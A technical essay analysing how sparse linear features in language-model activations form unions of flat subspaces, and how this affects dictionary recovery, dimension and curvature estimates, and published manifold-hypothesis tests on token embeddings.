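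Garfinkle and Hillar relax the theorem in several ways. Their version tolerates noise below a certain size, and the error in the recovered dictionary is then at most proportional to the noise. It also needs only m suitably chosen supports instead of all $\binom{m}{k}$, although the number of samples per support is still huge unless the rival codes also use few supports. The dictionary can sometimes be recovered even when the spark condition fails. In one of their examples, k = 2 and the dictionary has five perpendicular columns and a sixth that is the sum of the first, third and fifth. These four columns are linearly dependent, so some 2-sparse codes collide, meaning that different codes give the same activation. But if the six features are placed in order around a circle and only neighbouring pairs can occur together, no two permitted codes collide, and the data still determine the dictionary.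 So whether D can be recovered also depends on which features can occur together.

A feature that is active only when another feature is active cannot be recovered in this way. If "dog" is never active without "animal", every piece that contains the "dog" direction also contains the "animal" direction. One can then add any multiple of the "animal" direction to the "dog" direction and compensate by adjusting the strength of "animal". If strengths can be negative, the new dictionary fits equally well with equally sparse codes. The data therefore determine the line for "animal" and the plane containing both features, but not the line for "dog".

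Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested recovery with sparse autoencoders on artificial data with $m = 16$ features in 8 dimensions, $k = 3$ of them active at a time. Their 50,000 samples comfortably meet the conditions for random samples, because $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ is only 2,240. They matched each learned direction to a true one and averaged the overlaps. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps exactly the $k$ strongest features, scored 0.97, while a standard one scored 0.63. The data uniquely determined the dictionary in both cases, but this did not ensure that training would find it.

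On language-model activations the true directions are unknown, so Song and colleagues compared the dictionaries from separate training runs. TopK autoencoders scored about 0.80 for agreement between runs, which is higher than arbitrary choices of direction would give but lower than the theorem predicts for exact data. They argue that TopK training pushes towards the theorem's conditions, but these include zero reconstruction error, which real autoencoders don't reach. Even when the dictionary is agreed, the codes can differ. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still choose different supports on a non-negligible share of inputs.

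### Bias and always-on features

Sparse autoencoders usually add a learned bias vector b to every reconstruction, so that x = b + Da. This shifts the whole union without changing its shape. The pieces no longer pass through the origin, and those with no features in common now meet at b. Subtracting b undoes the shift.

An analysis that ignores the bias b has to fit each shifted k-dimensional piece with a subspace through the origin. The smallest such subspace has dimension k + 1, unless b lies in the span of the piece's features. Elhamifar and Vidal give the example of the lines x = −1 and x = +1 in a plane. The smallest subspace that contains either line is the whole plane, so an analysis that assumes subspaces through the origin can't separate them.

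A feature that is active on every input has a similar effect. If its strength never changes, it is part of the bias. If its strength varies, every piece contains the line along the feature's direction, and two pieces that have nothing else in common meet in that line instead of at a point. With r such features, all the pieces contain the same r-dimensional subspace, and the other features form a sparse union with k − r active at a time. The pieces still cross, but each crossing extends in r more directions.

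Always-on features weaken the uniqueness result. They always occur together, so the data can determine the subspace they span but not the individual directions within it. Every other feature is ambiguous in the same way that "dog" is relative to "animal", because adding a multiple of an always-on direction to it doesn't make the codes less sparse. Nelson and colleagues' conditions exclude this case because they require some pairs of inputs to share no active features. A practical remedy is to project the always-on subspace out of the activations before looking for sparse structure.

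### Noise and normalisation

Dense noise moves each activation in all d directions, so the pieces become slabs without exact edges or crossings. In the running example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each entry has a typical length of 0.28. If the 32 active strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the code has a length of about 3.3. The noise is therefore small compared with the code, but much larger than the weakest active strength, which averages 0.03. At distances below the length of the noise, the data spread in all 768 directions, which pushes estimates of local dimension towards d instead of k.

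A method that uses the dictionary can ignore most of this noise. Only the part within the 32-dimensional piece, typically about 0.06 long, can be mistaken for a change in the strengths of the active features. All of the noise affects methods that rely on raw distances between activations. A sparse autoencoder might therefore identify a feature correctly in data where a test based on neighbouring points detects no crossing.

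Normalisation changes the pieces. Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of an activation's entries, divides the result by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it replaces each feature direction with an adjusted one and reduces the space from 768 dimensions to 767. The division puts every vector at the same distance from the origin, $\sqrt{768}$ or about 27.7. A k-dimensional piece through the origin meets this sphere in a sphere of dimension k − 1, so a line becomes two opposite points and a plane becomes a circle. The division removes the overall strength of the features and keeps only the ratios between their strengths. The learned scale and shift then stretch the sphere and move its centre, which normally does not change the dimensions of the pieces.

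With four features, non-negative strengths and k = 2, normalising gives the edges of the tetrahedron again, now as arcs on the sphere. More generally, as long as the codes stay distinct, the normalised union is a copy of the simplicial complex K on the sphere. Pieces that share features still meet, but pieces with disjoint supports no longer touch, because the sphere leaves out the origin.

Elhamifar and Vidal recommend scaling data points to length 1 in some cases, because this doesn't change which subspace a point belongs to. That is true for pieces through the origin, but if a bias b lies outside the span of a piece's features, scaling can move points off the piece. Scaling the points of a horizontal line one unit above the origin in a plane, for example, gives half a circle, which is still one-dimensional. Normalising b + Da likewise keeps all k dimensions. The model therefore predicts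 that normalised activations have dimension k − 1 without a bias and k with such a bias. Which vector a study records also matters, because each block of GPT-2 normalises a copy of the activation and leaves the original unchanged.

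## What dimension and curvature estimates read on sparse data

Dimension estimators work from a finite list of points, and most use only the distances between them. They have no access to the dictionary or the supports, so their estimate for a union of k-dimensional pieces may not be k. The derivations below and the numbers calculated from them do not come from published sources, except where a source is named.

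### Counting points in a ball

A volume growth curve plots the logarithm of the number of data points inside a ball against the logarithm of the ball's radius, with the ball centered on one data point. If the data spread evenly over a line, doubling the radius doubles the count. On a plane the count quadruples, and in an n-dimensional flat space it grows by a factor of $2^n$, so the curve is a straight line with slope n.

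Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, use the curve to estimate curvature as well as dimension. For a small ball in a curved space, the volume is

$$v = K r^n \left(1 - \frac{Ric}{6(n+2)}\, r^2 + \dots\right),$$

where K is a constant and Ric is the scalar curvature, a number that compares the growth of balls with their growth in flat space. Taking logarithms gives

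$$\log v \approx \log K + n \log r - \frac{Ric}{6(n+2)}\, r^2.$$

Positive curvature, as on a sphere, bends the curve downward, and negative curvature, as on a saddle, bends it upward.

The estimate takes two steps. The method sorts the distances from a chosen point to all the others and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the count over a middle band of the curve. The slope is the estimated dimension $\hat n$. The curvature estimate is then the average of

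$$\frac{6(\hat n+2)}{r^2}\,\bigl(\text{fitted line} - \text{curve}\bigr).$$

The band leaves out the smallest balls, which contain too few points, and the largest, which may reach into other parts of the space. Robinson, Dey and Sweet treat a knee in the curve, where the slope changes abruptly, as a clear sign that the space is not a manifold.

They also tried the method on shapes with known answers. On a disc joined to a circle at one point, with a solid ball attached to part of the disc, it gave dimensions close to 2 for the disc, 1 for the circle and 3 for the ball, and the curves had visible knees. Curvature was much harder to estimate. For a flat disc of radius 1/2, whose curvature is zero, a quarter of the estimates were below −65 and a quarter were above 117. Dividing by r² magnifies small errors at short distances, and the edge of the disc also distorts the counts.

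The formula also assumes distances measured along the surface, while the method uses straight-line distances. With straight-line distances, a circle of radius 1 gives a curvature of −3/4 instead of 0, and a sphere of radius 1 gives 0 instead of 2. *Riemannian Geometry as Determined by the Volumes of Small Geodesic Balls* (Gray and Vanhecke) studies how far volumes measured along the surface determine its geometry. For straight-line balls, *Volume of a small Extrinsic Ball in a Submanifold* (Karp and Pinsky, 1989) finds that the correction depends on how the surface bends within the surrounding space. *Integral Invariants from Covariance Analysis of Embedded Riemannian Manifolds* (Álvarez-Vizoso, Kirby and Peterson, 2018) expresses the correction in terms of the mean and scalar curvatures. On a flat piece, these curvatures are zero and the two kinds of distance agree. A single evenly filled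 flat piece therefore gives a straight line, and any bend must come from its edges or from other pieces.

### Adding up the pieces

Take a point x on the piece $V_S$, and let another piece $V_T$ lie at distance δ from it. A ball of radius r around x does not touch $V_T$ until r exceeds δ. After that, by Pythagoras, it cuts out a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{r^2-\delta^2}$ within $V_T$. If each piece T has a constant density of points $c_T$, the count is

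$$N(r) = \sum_{T:\ \delta_T < r} c_T\, \omega_{|T|}\, (r^2-\delta_T^2)^{|T|/2},$$

where $\omega_n$ is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions. The sum includes the point's own piece, for which δ is zero.

If the features are orthonormal (at right angles and of length 1), switching off the features of x that are not in T gives the nearest point of $V_T$. So δ² is the sum of the squared strengths of the features in S but not in T. For a general dictionary, δ is the length of x minus its projection onto $V_T$.

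The slope of the curve is a weighted average over the pieces that the ball has reached. Each piece contributes

$$\frac{|T|\, r^2}{r^2-\delta_T^2},$$

weighted by its share of the points in the ball. This is always at least |T|, and it is very large when the ball has only just reached the piece. The slope at a given radius is therefore not an average of the dimensions present, and can exceed all of them.

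**A line lying in a plane.** Suppose some inputs have only the "dog" feature active, while others have "dog" and "French" together. The first group lies on a line and the second on a plane that contains it. From a point on the line, with λ points per unit length on the line and ρ points per unit area on the plane,

$$N(r) = 2\lambda r + \pi\rho r^2.$$

The slope rises from 1 at short distances, where the line dominates, to 2 at long distances, where the plane dominates. It reaches 1.5 at $r = 2\lambda/(\pi\rho)$. If λ and ρ are both 1,000, the slope is 1.14 at r = 0.1, 1.61 at r = 1 and 1.94 at r = 10.

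Curry and Speranzon (2026), in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, simulated a similar shape, a square room with a winding corridor attached. From a point in the corridor, the slope started at 1 and rose at a radius of about 0.3, when the ball reached the room. But at the junction the slope was already close to 2, so a dimension estimate there would miss the singular point. The formula for the line and plane allows for this, because if the line holds few points compared with the plane, the slope of 1 appears only at radii too small to measure.

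**Two four-dimensional pieces.** Let S = {1, 2, 3, 4} and T = {1, 2, 3, 5}, with orthonormal features and equal densities. A code on S is at distance δ from the other piece, where δ is the strength of feature 4. The number of points within r of the code is proportional to $r^4$ up to r = δ and to $r^4 + (r^2-\delta^2)^2$ beyond it. The log-log slope of this count stays at 4 until r = δ, then climbs to 4.83 at r = 1.31δ, even though both pieces are four-dimensional. It falls to 4.48 at 2δ and 4.08 at 5δ, and returns to 4 because a ball much larger than δ contains nearly the same amount of both pieces.

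This calculation allows negative strengths. If strengths can't be negative, each piece ends where one of its strengths reaches zero. The ball then loses part of its own piece at the same radius where it gains part of the other. The slope still rises, but only to about 4.3, and it dips slightly below 4 before settling.

The bump grows quickly with the number of pieces at the same distance. With 1,000 neighbouring four-dimensional pieces instead of one, the slope peaks at about 65. In the running example (d = 768, m = 16,384, k = 32), 16,352 pieces replace the weakest active feature with another, and all are equally far away in code space. If every piece were evenly filled, these alone would raise the slope from 32 to about 50, at a radius 1.6 times the weakest strength. About 134 million more pieces replace the two weakest features, and they come within range at a slightly larger radius.

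Whether the curve has a visible knee also depends on the dimension of the pieces. When the ball reaches a new line, the slope jumps to infinity for an instant, and when it reaches a new plane, the slope jumps by a finite amount. A piece of dimension 3 or more changes the slope gradually. For k = 32, the slope with a single extra piece peaks at only 32.6, when r is about 3.6δ. A smooth curve is therefore poor evidence that the data lie on one manifold.

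### Crossings can be straighter than their surroundings

At a point where several k-dimensional pieces cross, every δ is zero and each piece contributes a multiple of $r^k$, so the curve is a straight line of slope k, as it would be on a k-dimensional manifold. At the centre of an X, for example, the slope is 1. The curve for a point elsewhere on the arms bends, because a ball growing around that point eventually reaches the other line.

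Other estimators behave differently at a crossing. One common approach counts the directions in which the points near x vary substantially, which gives 2 at the centre of the X. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) applied a variance-based estimator to a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge and found dimension 1 along the main cables, 2 on the surface of the bridge, and 3 where the cables meet the columns. On sparse codes, such an estimator would count every feature that can switch on near x. Its estimate for a code with k − 1 active features could then be as high as m, while the code's volume growth curve has slope k.

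Curry and Speranzon compared several methods on an hourglass, whose two lobes meet at a single point, the neck. One method based on volume growth missed the neck. HADES, which looks for singular points directly, found it, but Curry and Speranzon report that HADES does not scale well to high-dimensional data.

A bend in the curve cannot show that two pieces cross, either. Two parallel four-dimensional sheets at distance δ give exactly the same curve as the two pieces above, but they never meet, so together they form a manifold. This manifold differs from a single sheet in its reach, the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has one nearest point on the manifold. For the parallel sheets the reach is δ/2. In their test of the manifold hypothesis, Robinson and colleagues count a change of slope as a rejection only at radii below the reach, which they have to estimate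 by inspecting the curves.

Distinguishing crossing pieces from parallel ones would require comparing curves from many points. Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026), in *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, assume that pieces cross at a positive angle, in which case the gap between them grows in proportion to the distance from the crossing. The radius at which each curve bends should therefore shrink towards zero as the chosen point approaches the other piece, whereas it stays the same between parallel sheets.

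### Negative curvature from flat pieces

When a ball reaches new pieces, it contains more points than a single flat piece would supply. The formula has only one way to account for extra volume, which is negative curvature. If the count at radius r exceeds the flat value by a small fraction ε, the implied curvature is

$$Ric \approx -\frac{6(n+2)\,\varepsilon}{r^2}.$$

For the two four-dimensional pieces, ε is 0.17 at r = 1.31δ, which corresponds to an estimated curvature of about −3.6/δ², even though both pieces are flat. The factor n + 2 makes the effect larger in high dimensions. With n = 500, an excess of 1% at r = 1 gives an estimated curvature of −30.

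The two-step regression does not use this formula directly, because its fitted line can account for some of the extra volume with a higher dimension. The sign is still provably negative if the slope rises throughout the band and the average covers the same radii as the fit.

A least-squares line through an upward-bending curve crosses it twice, lying below it at both ends of the band and above it in the middle. The gaps (line minus curve) add up to zero, and so do the gaps multiplied by log r. We can therefore subtract any straight-line function of log r from the weight 1/r² without changing the average of the weighted gaps. We subtract the one that equals 1/r² at the two crossings. Because 1/r² also bends upward as a function of log r, the remaining weight is positive outside the crossings, where the gaps are negative, and negative between them, where the gaps are positive. Every product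 of weight and gap is negative or zero, so the average is negative.

The same argument gives a positive curvature wherever the slope falls throughout the band. Robinson, Dey and Sweet also raise the intercept slightly to correct for a bias in K. This correction pushes the estimate upward, but it is small when the fit uses many points.

For the line in the plane, the slope rises at every radius, so the regression gives a negative curvature over any band of radii. The same holds wherever flat pieces of different dimensions pass through the same point, because the logarithm of a sum of different powers of r curves upward as a function of log r.

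For the two four-dimensional pieces, the estimates depend on the band of radii used in the fit. Fitting all radii up to 1.3δ, with very many points, gives a dimension of 4.2 and a curvature of about −0.66/δ², which is −66 if feature 4 has strength 0.1. Fitting from 0.8δ to 1.3δ gives a dimension of 4.4 and a slightly negative curvature, because the fitted line accounts for nearly all of the bend. A band that starts beyond 1.31δ gives a positive curvature.

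The sparse-features model can therefore produce strongly negative curvature estimates, such as those Robinson, Dey and Sweet report for token embeddings, but it doesn't predict them for every band. Robinson, Dey and Sweet adjust the start of the band to exclude points from other pieces, which would help where the pieces are well separated. With thousands of pieces at slightly different distances, there may be no usable band that contains points from only one piece. The size of the estimate is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the data, because multiplying all the vectors by 10 divides the curvature by 100.

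### Noise

Noise adds directions of variation at short distances. Robinson and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow strip in the plane. A ball smaller than the strip's width grows like a disc, with slope 2, while a much larger one grows like a line, with slope 1. They prove more generally that on a fibre bundle, a space that locally combines a signal with noise of the same dimension everywhere, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) take a sharp rise to mean that the point lies on a lower-dimensional "flare" attached to a higher-dimensional bulk. The two four-dimensional pieces show that the slope can also rise without such a difference in dimension.

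In high dimensions, the effect of noise on a flat piece has a simple approximate form. If each entry of each vector has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two points increases by about 2dσ². The slope for a k-dimensional piece becomes

$$\frac{k\, r^2}{r^2 - 2d\sigma^2},$$

which is the same expression as for a piece at distance $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$. It is very high just above that distance and falls towards k as r increases.

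If $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ is one tenth of δ in the example with two four-dimensional pieces, the slope is 5.3 at r = 0.2δ, 4.2 at 0.5δ and 4.04 just below δ. Above δ, the second piece raises the slope to almost 4.9 before it falls again. The model thus predicts a curve that falls, settles and then rises when the noise is much smaller than the distance to the next piece.

That condition fails in the running example because no range of radii is both large enough to exceed the noise and small enough to stay on a single piece. With σ = 0.01, noise separates two copies of the same activation by about 0.39, more than ten times the typical strength of the weakest active feature. The ball around a point reaches other pieces at almost the same radius as it reaches the point's own piece. Even if the point's own piece were the only one, the slope would not come within 10% of 32 until r reached 1.3.

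Benchmarks on data of known dimension suggest that noise is a serious problem for dimension estimators in general. Gupta, Nagarsekar and Shah (2025), in *eDCF*, describe estimates that are too high at fine scales and settle at lower values at coarser ones. On noisy synthetic data, their method found the exact dimension in up to 25.0% of cases, compared with 16.7% for a standard maximum-likelihood method and 12.5% for TwoNN, which uses only each point's two nearest neighbours.

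### More pieces than data points

The curves above assume that every piece contains many points. The running example has about $10^{99}$ possible supports of size 32. If all were equally likely, the chance that a million activations would include at least two with the same support would be about $10^{-88}$.

Almost every activation is the only data point on its piece, even though real features are not equally common. With the 100 common features from the earlier example, each active on 10% of inputs, two inputs match on all 100 only about once in 400 million pairs, and they would still have to match on the rarer features to share a piece.

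Even if every input had the same 32 active features, with strengths uniform between 0 and 1, finding 100 neighbours within 0.03 of a point would take about $10^{56}$ data points. That distance is the typical strength of the weakest active feature.

Existing theory and methods do not cover this case. Martinez and colleagues prove that their method recovers the number of strata and their dimensions, but they assume that each stratum keeps a fixed share of the data as the sample grows, and they leave a growing number of strata to future work. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (2019) states that no existing algorithm is accurate when a local patch contains fewer samples than its dimension, and a patch here has 32 dimensions and usually one sample.

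The published simulations use far fewer pieces. *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* (2020) includes one with ten balls in a line, with dimensions from 2 to 11 and 500 points in each. The local estimates in that study often depended strongly on the sample size, even though every piece had many points compared with the pieces of a sparse code.

An estimator instead measures the spread of distances between codes on different pieces. If two codes have no features in common, the squared distance between them in code space is the sum of their squared lengths. In the running example, nearly all pairs share no features when all supports are equally likely, so the calculation below ignores the pairs that do. With strengths again uniform between 0 and 1, the nearest 0.1% of other codes lie within a distance of 4.06 from a code of typical length, and half lie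 within 4.62. The slope of the volume growth curve is about 80 at 4.06 and about 20 at 4.62. It passes through 32 between these distances only because it falls continuously from 80 to 20.

These slopes depend mainly on how much the codes vary in length. If every active feature had strength 1, any two codes with no features in common would be exactly 8 apart, so the curve would jump at r = 8 and its slope there would be infinite. The local dimension would nevertheless be zero, because the codes could not vary within their pieces.

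Estimating dimension from the angles between neighbours gives a different wrong value. In n dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions averages 1/n, so the inverse of that average estimates the dimension. Three sparse codes of equal length that share no features form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at each code is 60 degrees. The squared cosine is then 1/4 and the estimate is 4, whatever the value of k. *ABID* (2020) found that angle-based estimators handled noise and overlapping subspaces better than distance-based ones on its synthetic data. That advantage presumably depends on having enough neighbours on each subspace.

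At these sizes, therefore, a measured slope that differs from k can refute the filling claim only if we have reason to think that many of the neighbours lie on the same piece as the chosen point. The claim is easier to check with an estimated dictionary, because we can then compare the strengths of a few features at a time across all the inputs where they are active.

### Short vectors near the origin

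The rule for squared distances also implies that when codes share no features, they all have the same nearest neighbours, the shortest codes in the dataset. Inputs with few or weak active features therefore end up close to everything else.

*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) describes this effect in tables of token embeddings. Two typical embeddings of length ρ are about $\rho\sqrt{2}$ apart because their directions are nearly perpendicular, while an embedding near the origin is only about ρ from either. A small cluster of short vectors therefore contains the nearest neighbours of thousands of other embeddings, all at nearly the same distance. TwoNN estimates dimension from the ratio of the second-nearest distance to the nearest, and a ratio close to 1 gives a very high estimate.

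TwoNN can greatly overestimate the dimension of sparse data. If a code of length 3.3 has two nearest neighbours of lengths 0.1 and 0.2 that share no features with it, its distances to them differ by about 0.14%. If all points had this ratio of distances, TwoNN would give a dimension of about 730, although each piece has only 32 dimensions.

Quemy tested this explanation by removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings. In GPT-2, the median small-radius dimension from Robinson and colleagues' procedure fell from 507 to 41. Removing a random tenth had no such effect on the estimators Quemy compared across models. Scaling every vector to length 1 usually gave estimates close to those from removing the shortest tenth.

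On sparse codes, scaling to length 1 removes the short vectors but brings back the problem of too few neighbours. Any two codes that share no features end up exactly $\sqrt2$ apart, and only shared features can bring two codes closer together. A code's nearest neighbours are then the codes that share strong features with it, so the estimate depends largely on which features tend to occur together. A low estimate after scaling can also be an underestimate. On Quemy's synthetic mixtures, estimates from cells of at most 800 points were accurate up to about 15 dimensions and increasingly too low above that.

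## Tests of the manifold hypothesis on token embeddings

Most of the evidence that language models violate the manifold hypothesis comes from two studies. Robinson, Dey and Sweet estimated local dimension and curvature in 2024, and Robinson and colleagues applied a formal statistical test in 2025. Both studied token embeddings, not activations, so comparing their results with the sparse-features model requires assuming that each token embedding is itself a sparse sum of feature directions. This is plausible for GPT-2, whose first activation for a token is the token's embedding plus a position vector, but neither study tests it. Uncited comparisons and calculations below do not come from published work.

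### Dimensions and curvatures in three models

Robinson, Dey and Sweet applied the volume growth method to GPT-2, Llemma-7B (a model trained on mathematical text) and Mistral-7B (a general-purpose model). They separated tokens that contain a digit from the rest.

| Model | Tokens | Number | Median dimension | Median curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Non-numeric | 48,563 | 498 | −63 |
| GPT-2 | Numeric | 1,694 | 15.8 | −2.39 |
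| Llemma-7B | Non-numeric | 31,972 | 10.5 | −169 |
| Llemma-7B | Numeric | 44 | 6.84 | −170 |
| Mistral-7B | Non-numeric | 31,985 | 5.64 | −5,036 |
| Mistral-7B | Numeric | 31 | 2.83 | −5,693 |

They concluded that the token embeddings of all three models form a stratified space whose strata have strongly negative curvature. In GPT-2, the growth curves of tokens such as # and $ have knees, and the dimensions of the non-numeric tokens fall into two groups. They also used t-SNE, which tries to place near neighbours close together, to draw the embeddings as a flat map, and found that the local dimension changes abruptly along a slice through it. The Llemma-7B curves have no clear knees, so the evidence for that model comes mostly from the map, which can distort the distances between groups.

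The sparse-features model also gives strata of different dimensions, because tokens can have different numbers of active features. But in this model every stratum is flat, and the negative estimates come from balls that reach extra pieces. The published estimates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The method's estimates for a flat disc varied so widely that GPT-2's median of −63 would not stand out among them. But random error alone doesn't explain the GPT-2 estimates, because they were all negative, while the errors for the disc fell on both sides of zero.

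Comparisons between the models are less reliable. Mistral-7B's median curvature is about 30 times Llemma-7B's, but making every vector in an embedding table 5.5 times shorter would raise its curvature by the same factor without changing its shape. The dimension estimates depend on where each fit began. In GPT-2, the fits started with a ball of 10 tokens. In Llemma-7B, roughly the nearest 100 tokens were all at the same distance from the token under study, and in Mistral-7B about 150 were, so Robinson, Dey and Sweet started those fits further out. They suspected that rounding of the coordinates caused the ties, but a cluster of short, nearly identical vectors would also produce them.

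### The manifold and fibre-bundle tests

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough, so a test on 50,257 points can reject only manifolds with limited bending. Robinson and colleagues include this limit in their null hypotheses (the assumptions being tested) by requiring a minimum reach.

The first null hypothesis is that the space near a token is a manifold without boundary. The growth curve should then have one slope at radii below the reach, and the test rejects the hypothesis if the slope changes significantly in either direction.

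The second hypothesis is that the space is a fibre bundle, like the narrow strip in the previous section, where the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. Let T be the whole space and S its lower-dimensional base, which for the strip is the line along its middle. Their theorem says that the volume of a small ball is of order $r^{\dim T}$ up to some radius ρ. Beyond ρ, the ball already spans the fibres and can grow only along the base, so the added volume is at most of order $(r-\rho)^{\dim S}$. A significant rise in slope therefore rejects both the fibre bundle hypothesis and the manifold hypothesis. They test for a rise at a smaller and a larger radius on the curve.

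Three GPT-2 tokens illustrate the method. The curve for # has a slope of about 53, with no significant change. The curve for ¢ changes slope at a radius of about 3.9, in the direction that a fibre bundle allows. The curve for $ changes slope at radii of 3.8 and 4.0, and the second change violates the fibre-bundle hypothesis. None of these changes meets the significance level of $10^{-3}$ used for the full results.

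The full test covered the same three models and Pythia-6.9B. The last two columns of the table give the median slopes over all tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | 0.1% of tokens | Reject fibre bundle, smaller radius | Reject fibre bundle, larger radius | Median slope, smaller radius | Median slope, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 389 | 14 |
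| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The tests reject the manifold hypothesis for 195 of about 165,000 tokens and the fibre bundle hypothesis for 23. The fourth column gives the number of tokens expected to have a p-value below $10^{-3}$ if every null hypothesis were true and each token had one uncorrected test. This number is close to the number of rejections in every model.

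How much this matters depends on whether the significance threshold applies to corrected p-values. Robinson and colleagues describe their p-values as accounting for multiple testing. Chance would explain almost none of the 195 rejections if the threshold applies to corrected p-values, but most of them if it applies to uncorrected ones. In the uncorrected case, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, would leave only seven tokens at an overall level of 5% per model. Each model would still have at least one token with a p-value too small to be a likely accident among so many tests. One irregular token is enough to reject the null hypothesis for the whole table, but a few isolated tokens would not show that irregularity is widespread.

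Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have identical vocabularies, yet no word or word fragment appears on both models' lists of rejected tokens. Robinson and colleagues conclude that training strongly affects where the irregularities lie. But false positives would also differ from model to model, so the lists don't show whether the rejected tokens are real irregularities.

### Rising slopes and varied dimensions

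The sparse-features model predicts a rising slope when a ball reaches a new piece that contains many data points. If tokens densely filled a small number of pieces, such rises would be common, and 23 fibre-bundle rejections would be surprisingly few. With thousands of features, however, the pieces outnumber the tokens, and the slope need not rise. The model is therefore compatible with the low count, but it predicts neither that count nor which tokens are irregular.

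Uneven density can also make the slope rise on a single flat piece. Suppose that tokens lie along a line, with one token per unit of length up to distance 1 from a chosen token and 100 per unit beyond. The number of tokens within radius r is 2r up to r = 1 and 2 + 200(r − 1) beyond it. The slope jumps from 1 to 100 at r = 1, although the line has no singular point and its dimension doesn't change. The theorem allows the density to vary, but its growth law holds only in balls small enough that the variation doesn't matter. Embeddings of related words form clusters, so a rise near the edge of a cluster is weak evidence of a crossing.

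The variation in estimated dimension also needs cautious interpretation. In GPT-2, a quarter of the smaller-radius slopes are below 20 and a quarter are above 531. The sparse-features model predicts variation, but many of the high values come from short vectors. When Quemy reran the released test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, 82% of them had smaller-radius slopes above 300, but none did after he removed the shortest tenth of the embeddings.

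In Llemma-7B, all three quartiles of the smaller-radius slope are exactly 4,096, the number of entries in each vector. This looks like a limit set by the software. A hundred neighbours at the same distance make the start of the curve almost vertical, so the slope would reach any upper limit there. In the earlier study, fits that left out these neighbours gave a median dimension of 10.5, close to the larger-radius median of 11. For Mistral-7B, the earlier median is 5.64 and the larger-radius median is 6. The earlier GPT-2 fits began at much smaller radii, and their median of 498 is similar to the smaller-radius value. Much of the apparent difference between GPT-2 and the other two models may therefore come from the choice of radii.

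### Why the median slope falls with radius

In every model the median slope is much lower at the larger radius. In GPT-2 it falls from 389 to 14. Noiseless data that fill flat pieces evenly and without edges can't produce this drop, because their slope starts at the dimension of the token's own piece and never falls below it as the radius grows.

Noise makes slopes fall, but it would have to be large to produce the slopes seen here. By the formula in the previous section, a 14-dimensional piece has a slope of 389 only when the ball's radius is about 2% greater than the distance that noise puts between two copies of the same point. The noise in each vector would then be about 0.7 times as long as that radius, which is hard to reconcile with a model that requires small noise. The slope would also fall too slowly. The two knees in the $ curve are about 5% apart in radius, and a 5% increase from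 that point would lower the slope only to about 108, not 14. This comparison is rough because the medians do not describe a single token.

Bounded strengths also make the slope fall, because the ball eventually runs out of new points as it grows. In the running example, with 50,257 codes that each have 32 active features and strengths uniform between 0 and 1, the slope is about 90 in a ball that contains ten other codes and about 20 in one that contains half of them. The slope therefore falls by a factor of 4.5 without any noise, compared with a factor of about 28 for GPT-2.

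Short vectors explain the fall in estimated dimension much better. In Quemy's rerun, removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings eliminated the fall. The median at the smaller radius dropped from 507 to 41, while the median at the larger radius rose from 46 to 57. Quemy's token sample and choice of radii differed from the original study's. The sparse-features model allows tokens with few or weak features to have short vectors, but it does not predict how many such tokens there should be. GPT-2's short embeddings tend to belong to frequent tokens, and the sparse-features model does not require frequent tokens to have weaker features.

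Quemy tested this explanation only on GPT-2. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the shortest tenth of the embedding vectors lowered an estimate for the whole table from 78 to 15, so short vectors probably matter there too.

### Cusps and pinch points

Robinson and colleagues also looked for irregular shapes directly. They projected the 4,096-dimensional embeddings of tokens near "ember" in Mistral-7B onto the three directions of greatest variance. In the plot, "ember" and "P" lie at sharp tips, which the researchers label as possible cusps. The tokens ":" and "ly" lie at narrow places between wider groups, labelled as possible pinch points. Their poster also marks groups of adverb endings and other word parts in the same plot. Of the four labelled tokens, only "ember" is on the list of significant rejections.

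A sharp tip in such a plot could be the corner of a flat wedge or a true cusp. A wedge narrows in proportion to the distance from its tip, while a cusp narrows faster. If both are 0.175 wide at distance 1, which corresponds to a wedge angle of 10 degrees, then at distance 0.1 the wedge is 0.0175 wide, and a cusp whose width shrinks with the square of the distance is 0.00175 wide. Telling them apart requires points very close to the tip, and few tokens are that close. In an evenly filled two-dimensional wedge, 1% of the points within distance 1 are also within distance 0.1. In six dimensions the share is one in a million, and Mistral-7B has only 32,016 tokens.

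Projection can also distort the shape of the data. It maps straight lines to straight lines, so a flat wedge stays flat, but it can make a wide wedge look like a thin spike. It can also create a cusp that isn't in the original space. The curve $(t, t^2, t^3)$ is smooth, but dropping the first coordinate gives $(t^2, t^3)$, which has a cusp at the origin. Projection can create false pinch points too, because two groups that are far apart in the discarded coordinates can appear to touch.

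The growth curve gives better evidence in principle. Its slope is 2 at the tip of an evenly filled two-dimensional wedge and 3 at the tip of the cusp above, because the cusp's area within distance $r$ of the tip grows like $r^3$. But this measurement also needs many points near the tip.

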